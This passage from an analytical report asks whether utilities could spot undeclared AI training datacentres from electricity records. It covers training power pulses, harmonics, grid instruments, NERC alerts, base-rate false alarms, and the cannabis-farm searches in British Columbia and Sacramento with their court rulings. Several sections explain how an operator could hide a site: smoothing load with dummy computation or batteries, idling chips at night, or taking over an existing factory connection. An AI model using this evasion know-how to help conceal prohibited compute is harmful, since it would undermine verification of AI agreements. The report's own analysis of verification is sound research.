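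The 96% figure has several caveats. Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part of the simulation themselves and haven't checked it against measured traces. They also tested whether the method could tell if a known datacentre was training or serving users, which is a different problem from picking a datacentre out of a town. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% false-alarm rate per recording gives about three false alarms per site per day. They reduce this to roughly 0.1% per day by combining evidence from successive recordings, but only for simulated datacentres. Stamping presses and piston compressors also have a regular rhythm, and the study doesn't show how often the method would flag them. Even within a datacentre, the method reacts to any steady rhythm. The A100's own power controller produced one at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, and some lawful batch inference may produce one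 too.

### Within one cycle of the current

Mains current goes through 50 or 60 cycles a second, depending on the country. An electric heater draws current in a smooth wave that follows the voltage. Computers need direct current, and the electronics that supply it can draw mains current unevenly within each cycle. This produces harmonics, which are extra components of the current at multiples of the mains frequency. On a 50 Hz grid, the fortieth harmonic is at 2,000 Hz, so an instrument has to take more than 4,000 readings a second to capture it.

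Harmonics are a poor way to recognise computing. Modern server power supplies contain circuits that correct most of the distortion, while LED lighting, electric car chargers and variable-speed motors also convert power electronically and produce harmonics. A distorted waveform therefore mainly shows that some kind of power electronics is in use, though a clean one could cast doubt on a claim that a building is full of old, uncorrected equipment. None of the classification studies above tested whether a harmonic pattern at the grid connection can identify a datacentre.

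### Which instruments do utilities have?

The table lists what each pattern requires. Utilities have put most of the high-speed instruments on the transmission network, far from the feeders where a 1 MW site would connect.

| Pattern | Readings needed | Instrument | Where utilities usually have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, flat load over days | One an hour | Smart meter or other interval meter | Most large customers in rich countries, fewer elsewhere |
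| Training pulse, 0.2 to 3 Hz | At least 2 a second, more than 6 to cover the whole range | Synchronised grid sensor, typically 30 to 60 readings a second | Mainly transmission substations and power stations |
| Distortion within a cycle | Over 4,000 a second | Waveform recorder | Some substations and very large customers, often saving data only after a disturbance |

Synchronised grid sensors, called phasor measurement units, use satellite time signals so that operators can compare readings from distant places. They take readings often enough to follow the training pulse. The transmission operator's ordinary readings, taken every few seconds, are too slow, and so are feeder logs. A fifteen-minute smart meter reading averages about 900 one-second pulses into a single number.

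NERC has tried to improve the measurements at large computing sites. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest grade, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC had also warned of a "high impact" risk from power fluctuations during AI training.

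Two of the seven actions in NERC's alert would help someone looking for undeclared training. NERC says grid companies should install recorders at computing sites or get access to existing ones. The recorders should run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when something happens. NERC also says grid planners should ask each site what it will be used for, such as AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or traditional computing. Under a further action, planners should review a site again if its use changes significantly, for example if a cryptocurrency mine becomes an AI training facility. A utility could then check a site's declared use against its recordings.

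NERC's alert states that its seven actions aren't mandatory and carry no penalties, although NERC's July update says companies "must implement" them. Companies only had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by 3 August. NERC's draft rules for registering computing loads start at 20 MW and apply only to sites connected at 60 kV or more. A 1 MW site on a feeder falls far below these thresholds, and an operator who lies about a building's purpose is unlikely to register it at any size.

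### What a fault on the grid can reveal

Datacentres also react in a recognisable way when the voltage dips. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the best-documented case. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. The line's automatic controls repeatedly tried to reconnect it, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 MW of load disappeared, all of it from datacentres, although no utility equipment had disconnected them.

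The datacentres had automatically switched to backup power. Many were set to do this after a certain number of voltage dips, typically three within a minute, and to stay on their own supply until a person reconnected them. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, demand on the grid fell by about 1,260 MW and stayed lower for hours.

The same thing has since happened on a larger scale. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, reports that about 3,800 MW of datacentre load dropped off on 22 July 2026 after another line failed. Total demand on PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW.

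A utility could use such a fault as a free test by listing the large customers nearby whose load vanished when it occurred and came back hours later, then checking which of them had declared a datacentre. Ordinary hourly meters would be enough for this, but they would miss many sites with battery backup that return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, because those absences are too short to stand out.

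The test would also produce wrong answers, because a fault may make a hospital switch to its generators or trip a factory's motors. NERC notes that oil and gas sites and cryptocurrency mines have dropped off in similar incidents, and its *Incident Review* (2026) covers the mines specifically. The utility can't choose when a fault happens, and a site far from the fault may not react.

This clue may not last. In July 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for computing loads. PJM expects rules in 2027 on staying connected through voltage dips. A datacentre that complied would no longer disconnect from the grid after a routine fault.

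### Why a smooth load proves nothing

The training pulse has the same problem, because grid operators want it removed. A regular swing in load at a natural frequency of a generator or a long transmission line can build up oscillations in it. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a utility's requirements that restrict variations between 0.1 and 20 Hz, which includes the entire range in which they saw the training pulse. Utilities may also limit how quickly a site raises or lowers its load.

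Operators can comply by running throwaway calculations on the chips whenever the real work pauses. Choukse and colleagues built software that does this and kept the slowdown of the main job below 5%, though the extra calculations waste energy. NVIDIA's GB200 systems have a similar function, which NVIDIA says lets the customer set a minimum power level and limit how fast the power changes. In a simulation with the recorded H100 job, a minimum of 90% of rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. Operators can instead put a battery or capacitor in the rack, which avoids most of this waste by charging while the chips wait and discharging while they calculate.

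Smoothing already works outside simulations. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that completely removed the training pulses on a large working cluster. *EasyRider* describes a rack power supply that turns an almost instant 80% drop in power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. A meter at the grid connection would then record the gradual change instead of the sudden drop.

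Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an inspector with access to the site could get around a battery by placing the meter between the battery and the chips. They add that a meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But a utility searching for an unknown site can measure only on its own side of the connection.

A missing pulse is therefore weak evidence against training. Suppose four in five training sites smooth their load completely, the others always show a pulse, and no other kind of site shows one. Finding no pulse at a suspicious site would then lower the odds of training there by only a fifth. It wouldn't help determine whether the site serves users or mines cryptocurrency, since neither activity produces a pulse.

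Some of the pattern can survive attempts to smooth it. Choukse and colleagues say that energy storage smooths fast variations more easily than slow ones, and that smoothing the change in power at the start and end of a whole run would take very large and expensive storage. The GB200's built-in power floor also leaves a variation of at least 20% of rated power, so it can't meet the strictest requirements alone. Older chips such as the H100 lack this function, which matters if an agreement tracks new chips and leaves hidden sites with only old ones. Operators of those sites could still smooth their power use with software or batteries.

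Smoothing also flattens the slower pattern. A site that fills the gaps between steps with throwaway computation draws more power on average, and its draw varies less. The utility's hourly data then shows a large, steady load much like that of a cold store or a continuously running factory.

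## Which ordinary consumers look the same, and how many false alarms follow?

Any business that can't stop at night has a high, flat load, so a utility that searches for such loads will mostly find factories, hospitals, cold stores and lawful datacentres. A country may have only a few hundred of these consumers above 10 MW, and officials could check each one, but a large country may have hundreds of thousands above 100 kW. A test that wrongly flagged only 1% of those would produce thousands of false alarms, far outnumbering the few unlicensed sites.

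### Look-alike loads from 10 MW down to 100 kW

In an appendix on power monitoring, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that an analyst would search utility records for a high, flat load. Most commercial buildings don't have one because they use much less power at night. Datacentres and cryptocurrency mines do, as do telephone exchanges, commercial buildings with a lot of refrigeration, and factories with continuous processes. Koopmanschap and Barten then ask which of these consumers draw as much power as a site of 10,000, 1,000 or 100 H100-equivalents, using their rounded figure of 1 kW each.

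At 10 MW, the factories that look like datacentres are smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, which run day and night. An aluminium smelter passes a steady current through pots of molten material, which freezes if the power fails for more than a few hours. A chip factory has to keep filtering the air in its clean rooms even when production slows. Paper mills and chemical plants take a long time to restart, so they normally stop only for maintenance or a fault. Koopmanschap and Barten also include large hospital and university campuses, though a campus's demand is probably less flat than a smelter's because offices and lecture halls empty in the evening.

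Lawful datacentres and cryptocurrency mines look most like unlicensed datacentres because they contain similar machinery. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), by the US Energy Information Administration, describes two mines on the site of a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, Texas. Their operators estimate that each could need up to 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a utility would see a continuous 10 MW load but couldn't tell from its size that it was an AI site.

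At 1 MW, the ordinary consumers that resemble a datacentre are large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. A telephone exchange is probably the hardest to distinguish, because it is full of electronics that run and need cooling all the time. A cold store's compressors work harder in warm weather, so its load should be higher in summer. A hospital runs its wards and ventilation overnight, but its clinics and kitchens follow the working day.

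At 100 kW, the consumers that look like a datacentre are mid-size businesses that have refrigeration or telecoms equipment, or that never close. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the United States has millions of them, which can't be right if each draws 100 kW continuously. Each would use 876 MWh a year, so two million would use about 1,750 terawatt-hours (TWh, or millions of MWh). That is 45% of the 3,900 TWh that EIA gives for all US demand in 2023, which would leave only 55% for homes, factories and all other businesses. Their number comes from a table that counts commercial buildings by floor area, and most of those buildings don't draw 100 kW around the clock. The true number is probably in the hundreds of thousands at most, which is still far too many to visit.

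Measured load factors would show how much these groups overlap, but Koopmanschap and Barten describe the look-alikes only in words. EIA assumes that mines use 80% of their maximum capacity on average, based on information from a few sites, but says it lacks the data for a well-sourced estimate. If a mine's peak load equals its capacity, that average gives a load factor of 0.8. This is below the 0.95 of the steady site in the previous section's example, perhaps because many mines shut down when electricity is expensive.

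The load factor also doesn't show when the load changes. A hospital that draws 1 MW for 16 hours and 0.7 MW for the other eight has a load factor of 0.9. A datacentre that serves users and is quieter at night could have the same load factor and a very similar daily curve. An analyst who set the cut-off at 0.95 would exclude the hospital but also miss the datacentre.

### How many lawful datacentres and mines are there?

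Koopmanschap and Barten took their datacentre counts from *Compute at Scale*, an earlier survey of the industry by Pilz and Heim (2023). Pilz and Heim estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 datacentres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Both ranges are 70% confidence intervals, so each has about a 30% chance of missing the true number.

The first range is the sum of two others. Pilz and Heim added up the sites that large technology companies report, checked the total against the industry's power consumption, and estimated that there are about 140 datacentres above 100 MW. From that they estimated another 400 or so between 10 and 100 MW, which an industry expert told them was probably the right order of magnitude. The count of smaller sites is much less certain. Pilz and Heim compared it with commercial listings that implied world totals from just under 5,000 to about 21,000,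 and they expected to have missed many small company-owned datacentres and many sites in China.

The estimates don't include a count of datacentres above 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that there are between 1,325 and 30,000, but 1,325 is the top of the range for sites above 10 MW. The estimates support a lower limit of only 335, so the number above 1 MW is uncertain by a factor of about 90.

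Newer counts suggest that the 2023 figures are now too low for large sites. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) counts 1,136 large datacentres run by hyperscale providers (the biggest cloud and internet companies) at the end of 2024. Synergy's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) reports 1,297 by the third quarter of 2025. That is almost as many large sites as the top of Pilz and Heim's range, which covers all operators.

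Hyperscale providers have only 48% of the world's datacentre capacity, while firms' own datacentres have 32% and other co-location sites 20%, according to a Synergy estimate reported in *Hyperscalers Make Up Nearly Half of Global Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026). The number of datacentres above 10 MW worldwide is therefore probably well over 1,325, although some of the sites that Synergy counts may be smaller than 10 MW.

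The number of very large sites could rise quickly. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals for datacentres above 100 MW in the first half of 2026. Pilz and Heim estimated that about 140 existed in 2023. Developers won't build all of the proposed sites, but each licensed one they build adds a lawful load that resembles an unlicensed datacentre's.

EIA identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the US and had capacity figures for 101 of them, which total 10,275 MW, or an average of 102 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten mistakenly give that total as the combined capacity of all 137. The other 36 would add an unknown amount.

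EIA found the mines by searching trade publications, company accounts, news articles and the internet, and by using mining firms' replies to letters from members of Congress. It then matched some of the mines to power stations in its own records. It didn't look for flat loads in utility data. EIA says that would be difficult because mines range from single workstations to massive datacentres, are scattered among millions of customers, and move to wherever power is cheap. It estimates that US Bitcoin mines used between 25 and 91 TWh of electricity in 2023. The range is this wide even though the industry is lawful and the US has detailed energy statistics.

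EIA tried to replace these estimates with a compulsory survey. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that EIA withdrew the survey on 1 March 2024 during negotiations with mining companies that had gone to court. EIA hadn't tried again by April 2026, and the briefing still uses the count of 137. It also cites a newer count for New York from a draft report of May 2025, which lists 11 mining operators. Together they use about 7.7 TWh a year, or 80 MW each on average.

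### Homes, heating and electric cars

A single home uses too little electricity to look like a datacentre. EIA puts the average US home at 10,791 kWh a year, an average of 1.2 kW, so a 100 kW site uses as much as about 80 homes. Homes make detection harder when the analyst has only the combined reading from a transformer or feeder, either because the customers' meters store no interval data or because the site bypasses its meter. The analyst then has to separate the site's flat load from household demand that changes with the weather and the time of day.

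Suppose the homes and shops on a feeder draw 12 MW on the coldest winter evening and 2 MW on a mild spring night. A 1 MW datacentre would add 8% to the winter peak and 50% to the spring minimum. The analyst should therefore compare each year's lowest readings, taken when neither heating nor air conditioning is running. In a hot country the season of low demand may last only a few weeks, and where people heat water electrically overnight, the minimum may fall at another time of day.

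Electric cars add load at night, when other demand is low. A car that uses 2,500 kWh a year and charges during six cheap hours each night draws an average of 1.1 kW in those hours. About 900 such cars would add 1 MW to the feeder every night, as much as the datacentre. The datacentre keeps drawing power after the cars stop charging in the morning, so the analyst can tell them apart by checking whether the load has risen by the same amount at every hour. Rooftop solar panels complicate that check because they lower the feeder's daytime reading and could cancel the increase around noon.

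At a small transformer, electric cars charging at the same time can be mistaken for a computing site. A typical home charger draws about 7 kW, so 14 cars draw about as much as a site of 100 H100-equivalents at 1 kW each. Heat pumps have a similar effect in winter but, unlike car chargers, may run for days during a cold spell. A week of readings might then look like a newly opened computing site, while a full year would show the load disappearing in spring.

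Businesses that switch from fuel to electricity also cause sudden steps in demand. A bus depot that installs twenty 50 kW chargers can add 1 MW overnight. A factory that replaces its gas boiler with a 10 MW electric one adds 10 MW. If the factory never closes, the new load may be as steady as a datacentre's.

Requests for new connections in Texas give some idea of how often a large new load is something other than computing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the grid operator ERCOT was tracking requests for about 226 GW from large consumers in December 2025. Datacentres accounted for 73% of this and cryptocurrency mines for 9%, which leaves about 41 GW for other uses. Many of these projects may never open. Still, a very large new load in Texas is more likely than not to be a datacentre, and such datacentres are nearly always lawful. The figures don't cover loads of 1 MW, where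 bus depots, cold stores and electric boilers probably make up more of the total.

### How the base rate turns look-alikes into false alarms

How far an investigator can trust an alarm depends on the base rate, the share of all screened consumers that really are unlicensed datacentres. It also depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of unlicensed sites it flags, and on its false-alarm rate, the share of lawful consumers it flags. Bayes' theorem combines them:

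share of alarms that are real = s × p ÷ [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here s is the sensitivity, p the base rate and f the false-alarm rate.

If a country had 1,000,000 business consumers and ten of them were unlicensed datacentres, a test with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 9.5 of the ten on average. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 lawful businesses. An investigator who picked an alarm at random would have about a 1 in 1,050 chance of visiting an unlicensed datacentre.

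Now suppose the analyst screens only the 2,000 consumers above 10 MW, and five of them are unlicensed datacentres. On average, the same test flags 4.75 of the five and about 20 of the other 1,995, so nearly one alarm in five is real. This improvement comes entirely from the base rate, which has risen from one in 100,000 to one in 400.

The table shows how these results change with the false-alarm rate. All the inputs are illustrative, and the sensitivity is 95% throughout.

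| Consumers screened | Unlicensed sites | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real sites flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 106 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1% | 20 | 4.75 | 1 in 5 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10% | 200 | 4.75 | 1 in 43 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 30% | 600 | 4.75 | 1 in 127 |

If an official needs half a day to deal with each alarm, 25 alarms take about two and a half weeks. Ten thousand alarms take 5,000 working days, or roughly a year's work for 23 people, nearly all of it spent on innocent businesses. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 420 among the large consumers and one in 105,000 among all businesses.

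An investigator can't even tell from the number of alarms whether any unlicensed sites exist. If each lawful business has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the total for a million businesses will typically vary by about 100 either way, so ten real sites would not be noticeable. Among the 2,000 large consumers, the total typically varies by between four and five alarms, about the same as the number of real sites.

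A false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic for a test based only on size and flatness, because it flags every lawful consumer with a large, flat load. Pilz and Heim think roughly a third of the world's datacentres are in the United States. If that also holds for those above 10 MW, their 2023 estimate implies 110 to 440 such sites there. The test would flag most of them, in addition to any smelters and paper mills. The false-alarm rate in a utility's first search among its largest customers may therefore be closer to the 30% row, although nobody seems to have measured it.

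Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because it would flag many of the same customers again. A telephone exchange with a flat load in March will have a flat load in April. A second test at 1% would cut 10,000 false alarms to 100 only if false alarms were independent from month to month. Kimpson and colleagues warn that their detector for training pulses could have the same problem, because a real site might have a persistent background rhythm that sets off the alarm for weeks. They suggest calibrating the method on the facility's own recordings, but a utility screening unknown customers can't do that, because it doesn't know which recordings are free of training.

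The 95% sensitivity is also an assumption, and a datacentre operator can lower that figure. A datacentre that idles a third of its chips for eight hours every night would have a daily curve closer to a hospital's and would lose only about 11% of its computing time. Loosening the test to catch such a site would also flag more hospitals.

This difficulty is one reason some researchers would rather track AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following the chips through their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Only a few companies make the chips, so an inspector can start with a short list of suppliers instead of screening every business in the country.

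### How other records reduce false alarms

The most useful record is a list of licensed datacentres and mines, because it rules out sites that no meter could distinguish from unlicensed ones. It works only if the list is nearly complete, and the European Union's energy reporting rules show how incomplete such a list can be. According to the European Commission, the duty to report applies above 500 kW. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* summarises the Commission's 2025 review, which found that about 770 datacentres had reported. That was roughly 36% of the number that the reviewers thought should have, so almost 1,400 were missing.

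If the same thing happened under a licensing law, each missing site would count as an unlicensed datacentre, so flagging it wouldn't strictly be a false alarm. An investigator looking for a concealed AI site would still have to work through them all. Letters and fines could shrink that group before anyone examined the electricity data. Voluntary surveys also help, because lawful operators who reply can be ruled out, though a hidden operator won't take part. In March 2026, EIA announced three voluntary pilot studies of datacentre energy use, and it plans compulsory surveys later.

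Industry codes would remove many of the rest. Tax and statistics offices usually give each business a code for what it does, and a utility may hold something similar from the connection application. Since 2022, New York's grid operator has required large consumers, including datacentres and mines that meet its criteria, to submit data for its demand forecasts. But the customer normally supplies the description, so an analyst who excludes cold stores will also exclude a datacentre operator who registers as one.

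It would be safer to use the code to choose what to compare the site with. Real cold stores in the same region should all draw more power in a heatwave. A datacentre's load should rise less, because cooling is only a small part of it, so a supposed cold store whose load barely changes would deserve a closer look. This comparison also lets an analyst ignore a steady load at a telephone exchange, where it is normal, and question the same load at a furniture warehouse.

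Employment and output data can help check whether the declared business exists at the right scale. A hospital that draws 1 MW employs many people, while a datacentre of that size needs very few. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 MWh, so a smelter that draws 10 MW all year should sell about 6,000 tonnes. If its tax records show sales of 500 tonnes, most of the electricity was used for something else. This check fails for highly automated businesses, and it is weak where a real factory contains a small datacentre. A 1 MW datacentre inside a 10 MW factory could go unnoticed because efficiency ordinarily varies that much between plants.

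Checking when a load began can rule out most old industry. NVIDIA released the H100 in 2022, so a paper mill whose load has barely changed since 1995 is a poor candidate. Electricity records can show the start date very clearly. EIA looked at five small power stations in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where cryptocurrency miners had set up, and found that the stations' combined output rose sharply from 2021, when the miners arrived. But EIA already knew about these mines from press and company reports, so the rise confirmed their arrival rather than revealing it. Checking start dates also misses an operator who takes over an existing load, for example by converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI.

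Used together, these records could remove most false alarms, as an invented example shows. Suppose 600 of the 1,995 lawful consumers above 10 MW have flat loads, so a utility with only meter data would have 600 false alarms. Of these consumers, 200 are licensed datacentres or mines, and a register that is 95% complete removes 190 of them. The analyst sets aside another 360 that are factories and campuses drawing the same power as before 2020. Payroll and output records explain 30 of the remaining 50. That leaves 20 false alarms beside the 4.75 real sites, the same result as the test with a 1% false-alarm rate.

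Each of these steps can also remove an unlicensed datacentre from the list. If the check on dates and the check on staff and output each wrongly clear one in ten, the expected number still on the list falls from 4.75 to about 3.8 of the original five. The checks will tend to miss the best-hidden sites, such as a datacentre that took over an old factory's connection and kept part of the factory running.

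## What did the search for indoor cannabis farms show?

The false-alarm rates in the previous section were assumptions. Some real numbers come from British Columbia and California, where police and inspectors spent years searching electricity records for indoor cannabis farms. The records led them to many farms, but also to homes that used a lot of power for innocent reasons. Courts in both places eventually restricted the searches.

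### Why a farm looks like a small computing site

Cannabis grown indoors needs strong lamps for much of the day. The lamps turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the grower removes with fans and air conditioning. Servers also turn nearly all their electricity into heat and need cooling, and either operation can be in a house that uses far more power than its neighbours.

The lamps also follow a timetable. City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), a court filing that describes how the city's police searched, says that growers usually give young plants 18 hours of light a day and mature plants 12. The lamps alone would therefore have a load factor of 0.75 or 0.5, compared with about 0.95 for a steady datacentre.

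The table compares the thresholds used in the two searches with computing sites that run at full power for a 30-day month.

| Load | Energy in a month | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Average US home | 900 kWh | 1.2 kW |
| British Columbia's threshold (93 kWh a day) | 2,790 kWh | 3.9 kW |
| Sacramento's latest threshold | 2,800 kWh | 3.9 kW |
| Sacramento's threshold in 2014 | 7,000 kWh | 9.7 kW |
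| One server with eight H100s, plus cooling | 9,500 kWh | 13 kW |
| 16 H100s, plus cooling | 19,000 kWh | 27 kW |
| 1 MW datacentre | 720,000 kWh | 1,000 kW |

A single eight-chip server in a spare room would use more than three times either 3.9 kW threshold. So a search for cannabis farms is a fair test of whether a utility could find the smallest computing sites, those near the 16-chip level at which one proposed AI agreement would start monitoring.

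### British Columbia's safety inspections

A 2006 British Columbia law required electricity companies to tell municipalities which residents had certain patterns of power consumption, according to *Arkinstall v. The City of Surrey* by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, which intervened in the court case of that name. The threshold was reportedly 93 kWh a day, about three times the consumption of an average US home. The stated purpose was electrical safety, because illegal growers often overload or rewire a house.

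The city of Surrey had started earlier, in 2004. Media Awareness Project's *Grow Op Program Will Continue, Fire Chief Says* (2010), an archived local news report, describes how teams of fire, bylaw and police officers visited homes where the utility BC Hydro reported unusually high electricity use. The occupants had 72 hours to allow an inspection. Pitt Meadows, a smaller city, introduced a programme in 2007 and gave only 24 hours' notice. Maple Ridge News' *Appeals Court Strikes Down Safety Inspection Bylaw* (2010) reports that owners there had to pay $3,000 if the team found evidence of a farm.

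Media Awareness Project's *Electrical Safety Bylaw Ruled Unconstitutional* (2010) credits the bylaw in Richmond, another city near Vancouver, with helping to shut down 91 cannabis farms. According to the Media Awareness Project report on Surrey, the number of farms there had fallen dramatically. But we can't tell from either claim how often the consumption data was wrong. For that, we would also need to know how many homes the teams visited without finding a farm. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because a grower with three days' notice could clear out the plants before the inspectors came.

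The best-documented visit was probably a false alarm. In 2005, inspectors visited the Surrey home of Jason Arkinstall and Jennifer Green because of its high electricity use. CTV News describes a large house with an indoor pool, a steam room, a hot tub, a greenhouse and central air conditioning, which could easily account for the consumption. The couple denied ever having a farm. They refused to let the inspectors in if police came with them without a warrant. After more than a year, the city cut off their power and they moved to a hotel.

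The couple sued. The trial judge upheld the inspection law but ruled that the police had needed a warrant and that the city had acted unlawfully in disconnecting the house, according to Media Awareness Project's *Police Need Search Warrant For Marijuana Inspections*. On 20 May 2010, in Arkinstall v. Surrey, the province's Court of Appeal struck down the provisions that allowed inspectors to enter homes without a warrant, because they violated the protection against unreasonable searches in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms (BCCLA, 2010).

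The ruling covered the inspectors' entry into the house, not the consumption data that had led them there. Richmond suspended its bylaw, but Surrey's fire chief said his teams would carry on and get administrative warrants, which would take some extra time.

### Sacramento's lists of high users

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) is a publicly owned utility in California with about 650,000 customers. From 2014 it gave police lists of customers who used a lot of electricity, usually one zip code at a time. Much of what the public knows about these lists comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, brought in 2022 on behalf of two residents and a community organisation.

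EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), a summary of the evidence that the residents' side and the city agreed on, shows how the early searches worked. In May 2016 a police officer asked for "houses/warehouses" using over 5,000 kWh a month in five zip codes. He told the SMUD analyst that he would accept a lower threshold if it would "still almost guarantee a grow". The analyst sent back 222 addresses, all labelled as growing, and had crossed out many others.

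SMUD was much less confident when it had to defend the practice. Its lawyers argued in *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) that the meters cannot identify devices and that any explanation of a usage pattern is a "deductive guess" until someone sees the equipment. This account is closer to what hourly readings can support, because they show only when a house draws power and how much, and the analyst has to infer the rest.

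The lists also changed a lot over short periods. In September 2017, SMUD sent an officer 212 addresses in zip code 95824 that used at least 5,000 kWh a month. When the officer asked again the following January, with the same threshold, the list had 72. Raids may have closed some farms, but the end of the air-conditioning season could also have shortened the list, so the drop doesn't show how many farms had closed.

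By July 2023 the police had settled on two filters, according to the City of Sacramento's filing. About every three months, they asked SMUD for a list of all residential customers in each zip code who used at least 2,800 kWh a month. The police removed the addresses outside the city and returned the list. SMUD then checked the hourly readings of the remaining customers and kept those whose power use followed a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle.

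A household on the final list that used less than 8,000 kWh generally received a letter giving it 30 days to correct any violation and contact the police. If it didn't reply, the police usually asked SMUD for newer readings to see whether the pattern had continued. For households above 8,000 kWh, the police skipped the letter and investigated directly, for instance by looking at the house from the street, and applied for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

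### How often were the lists wrong?

EFF says SMUD passed more than 33,000 tips about high-use households to police over a decade. Some homes probably appear in that total several times, because the police kept asking about the same zip codes. SMUD's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could put a customer over the threshold, and one analyst said he had used 3,500 kWh himself the month before.

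Alfonso Nguyen, one of the residents who sued, says he was wrongly flagged. According to EFF, sheriff's deputies arrived unannounced, accused him of growing cannabis on the basis of a SMUD tip, demanded to search his home and threatened to arrest him when he refused. He has never grown cannabis and uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. SMUD disputes that anyone suing it was subject to the data sharing they complained about.

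The closest thing to a measurement comes from July 2023. According to a summary of EFF's court brief posted under the title *Electronic Frontier Foundation*, SMUD sent police data on more than 10,000 customers that month. Police shortened the list, leaving an analyst with 4,800 locations to check for patterns, and only four homes were flagged for possible "pattern usage". If he checked all 4,800, about one in 1,200 were flagged.

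These figures come second-hand from one side in a lawsuit, so they don't give an exact error rate. Some of the four may have been innocent, and the filter may have missed farms among the rest. Still, the figures show that high consumption alone was weak evidence of a farm. The first filter picked out roughly 1.5% of all customers. Among those whose readings the analyst then checked, nearly all lacked the pattern the police were looking for, as the base-rate calculation would predict for a rare target.

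The city's strongest figure in defence of the programme came from its expert, who found that nearly 97% of investigations into illegal cannabis farms had started from SMUD's data. This shows that the police relied on the data, but not what share of the flagged homes held a farm. If officers hardly looked for farms in any other way, the figure would be close to 100% even if most tips were wrong and most farms went unnoticed.

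People also added clues unrelated to electricity. EFF quotes SMUD analysts who described one suspicious home as "4k, Asian" and noted of another that "multiple Asians have reported there". SMUD replied that one of these exchanges began with a tip that already described the suspects as Asian, questioned whether the other message was genuine, and denied any discriminatory scheme. Whatever the explanation, the vague signal left room for investigators to rely on their own assumptions about who was likely to be guilty.

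### How the Sacramento case ended

The police made their last request to SMUD in November 2024. On 20 November 2025, a judge ruled that sharing the lists with police had broken a California law that protects the confidentiality of customers' electricity data. The law lets a utility give data to police for an "ongoing investigation", and SMUD had printed that phrase on its request form. The judge held that regular requests for whole zip codes, made without any sign that a particular crime had occurred, were not an investigation.

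Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) followed on 8 January and ordered SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code without an ongoing investigation. But the court rejected the residents' claim that the searches violated California's constitution, found in favour of the city and its police chief, and ruled that the community organisation had no standing to sue. In March, EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) asked for about $2.09 million in fees. It describes more than four years of work and nearly 100,000 pages of evidence, and says that SMUD had kept little of its correspondence with the police.

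### What the law protects

The Sacramento residents won because of a state privacy statute. Constitutional protection for electricity data is weaker and varies by court, as three cases show.

Kyllo v. United States (2001) concerned a house in Oregon that federal agents had scanned with a thermal camera from a car across the street. The roof over the garage and one wall were unusually warm, and the agents used this, together with informants' tips and electricity bills, to get a search warrant. They found more than 100 cannabis plants. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the scan was a search and needed a warrant, because the agents had used a device that was not in general public use to learn about the inside of a home. The phrase "general public use" leaves some doubt about how the rule applies now that anyone can buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

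Canada's Supreme Court was more permissive in R. v. Gomboc (2010). Police in Calgary had asked the power company to record how much current a suspect's house drew. The company put a device on the supply line for about five days, and the readings matched the lighting cycle of a cannabis farm. The police had no warrant for the device, but seven of the nine judges accepted the evidence. Four of them thought the recording revealed too little about life in the home to be private. The other three relied on an Alberta regulation that allowed the company to share customers' data with police unless the customer had asked it not to. In a province without such a regulation, the same recording might have been unlawful.

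In Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville (2018), a US federal appeals court considered a city-owned utility in Illinois that used ordinary smart meters to record each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The court held that this was a search, because readings so close together can reveal when people are at home and what they are doing. It allowed the practice because the city collected the data to run the grid and not to prosecute anyone. It warned that it might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or if the police had easier access to them.

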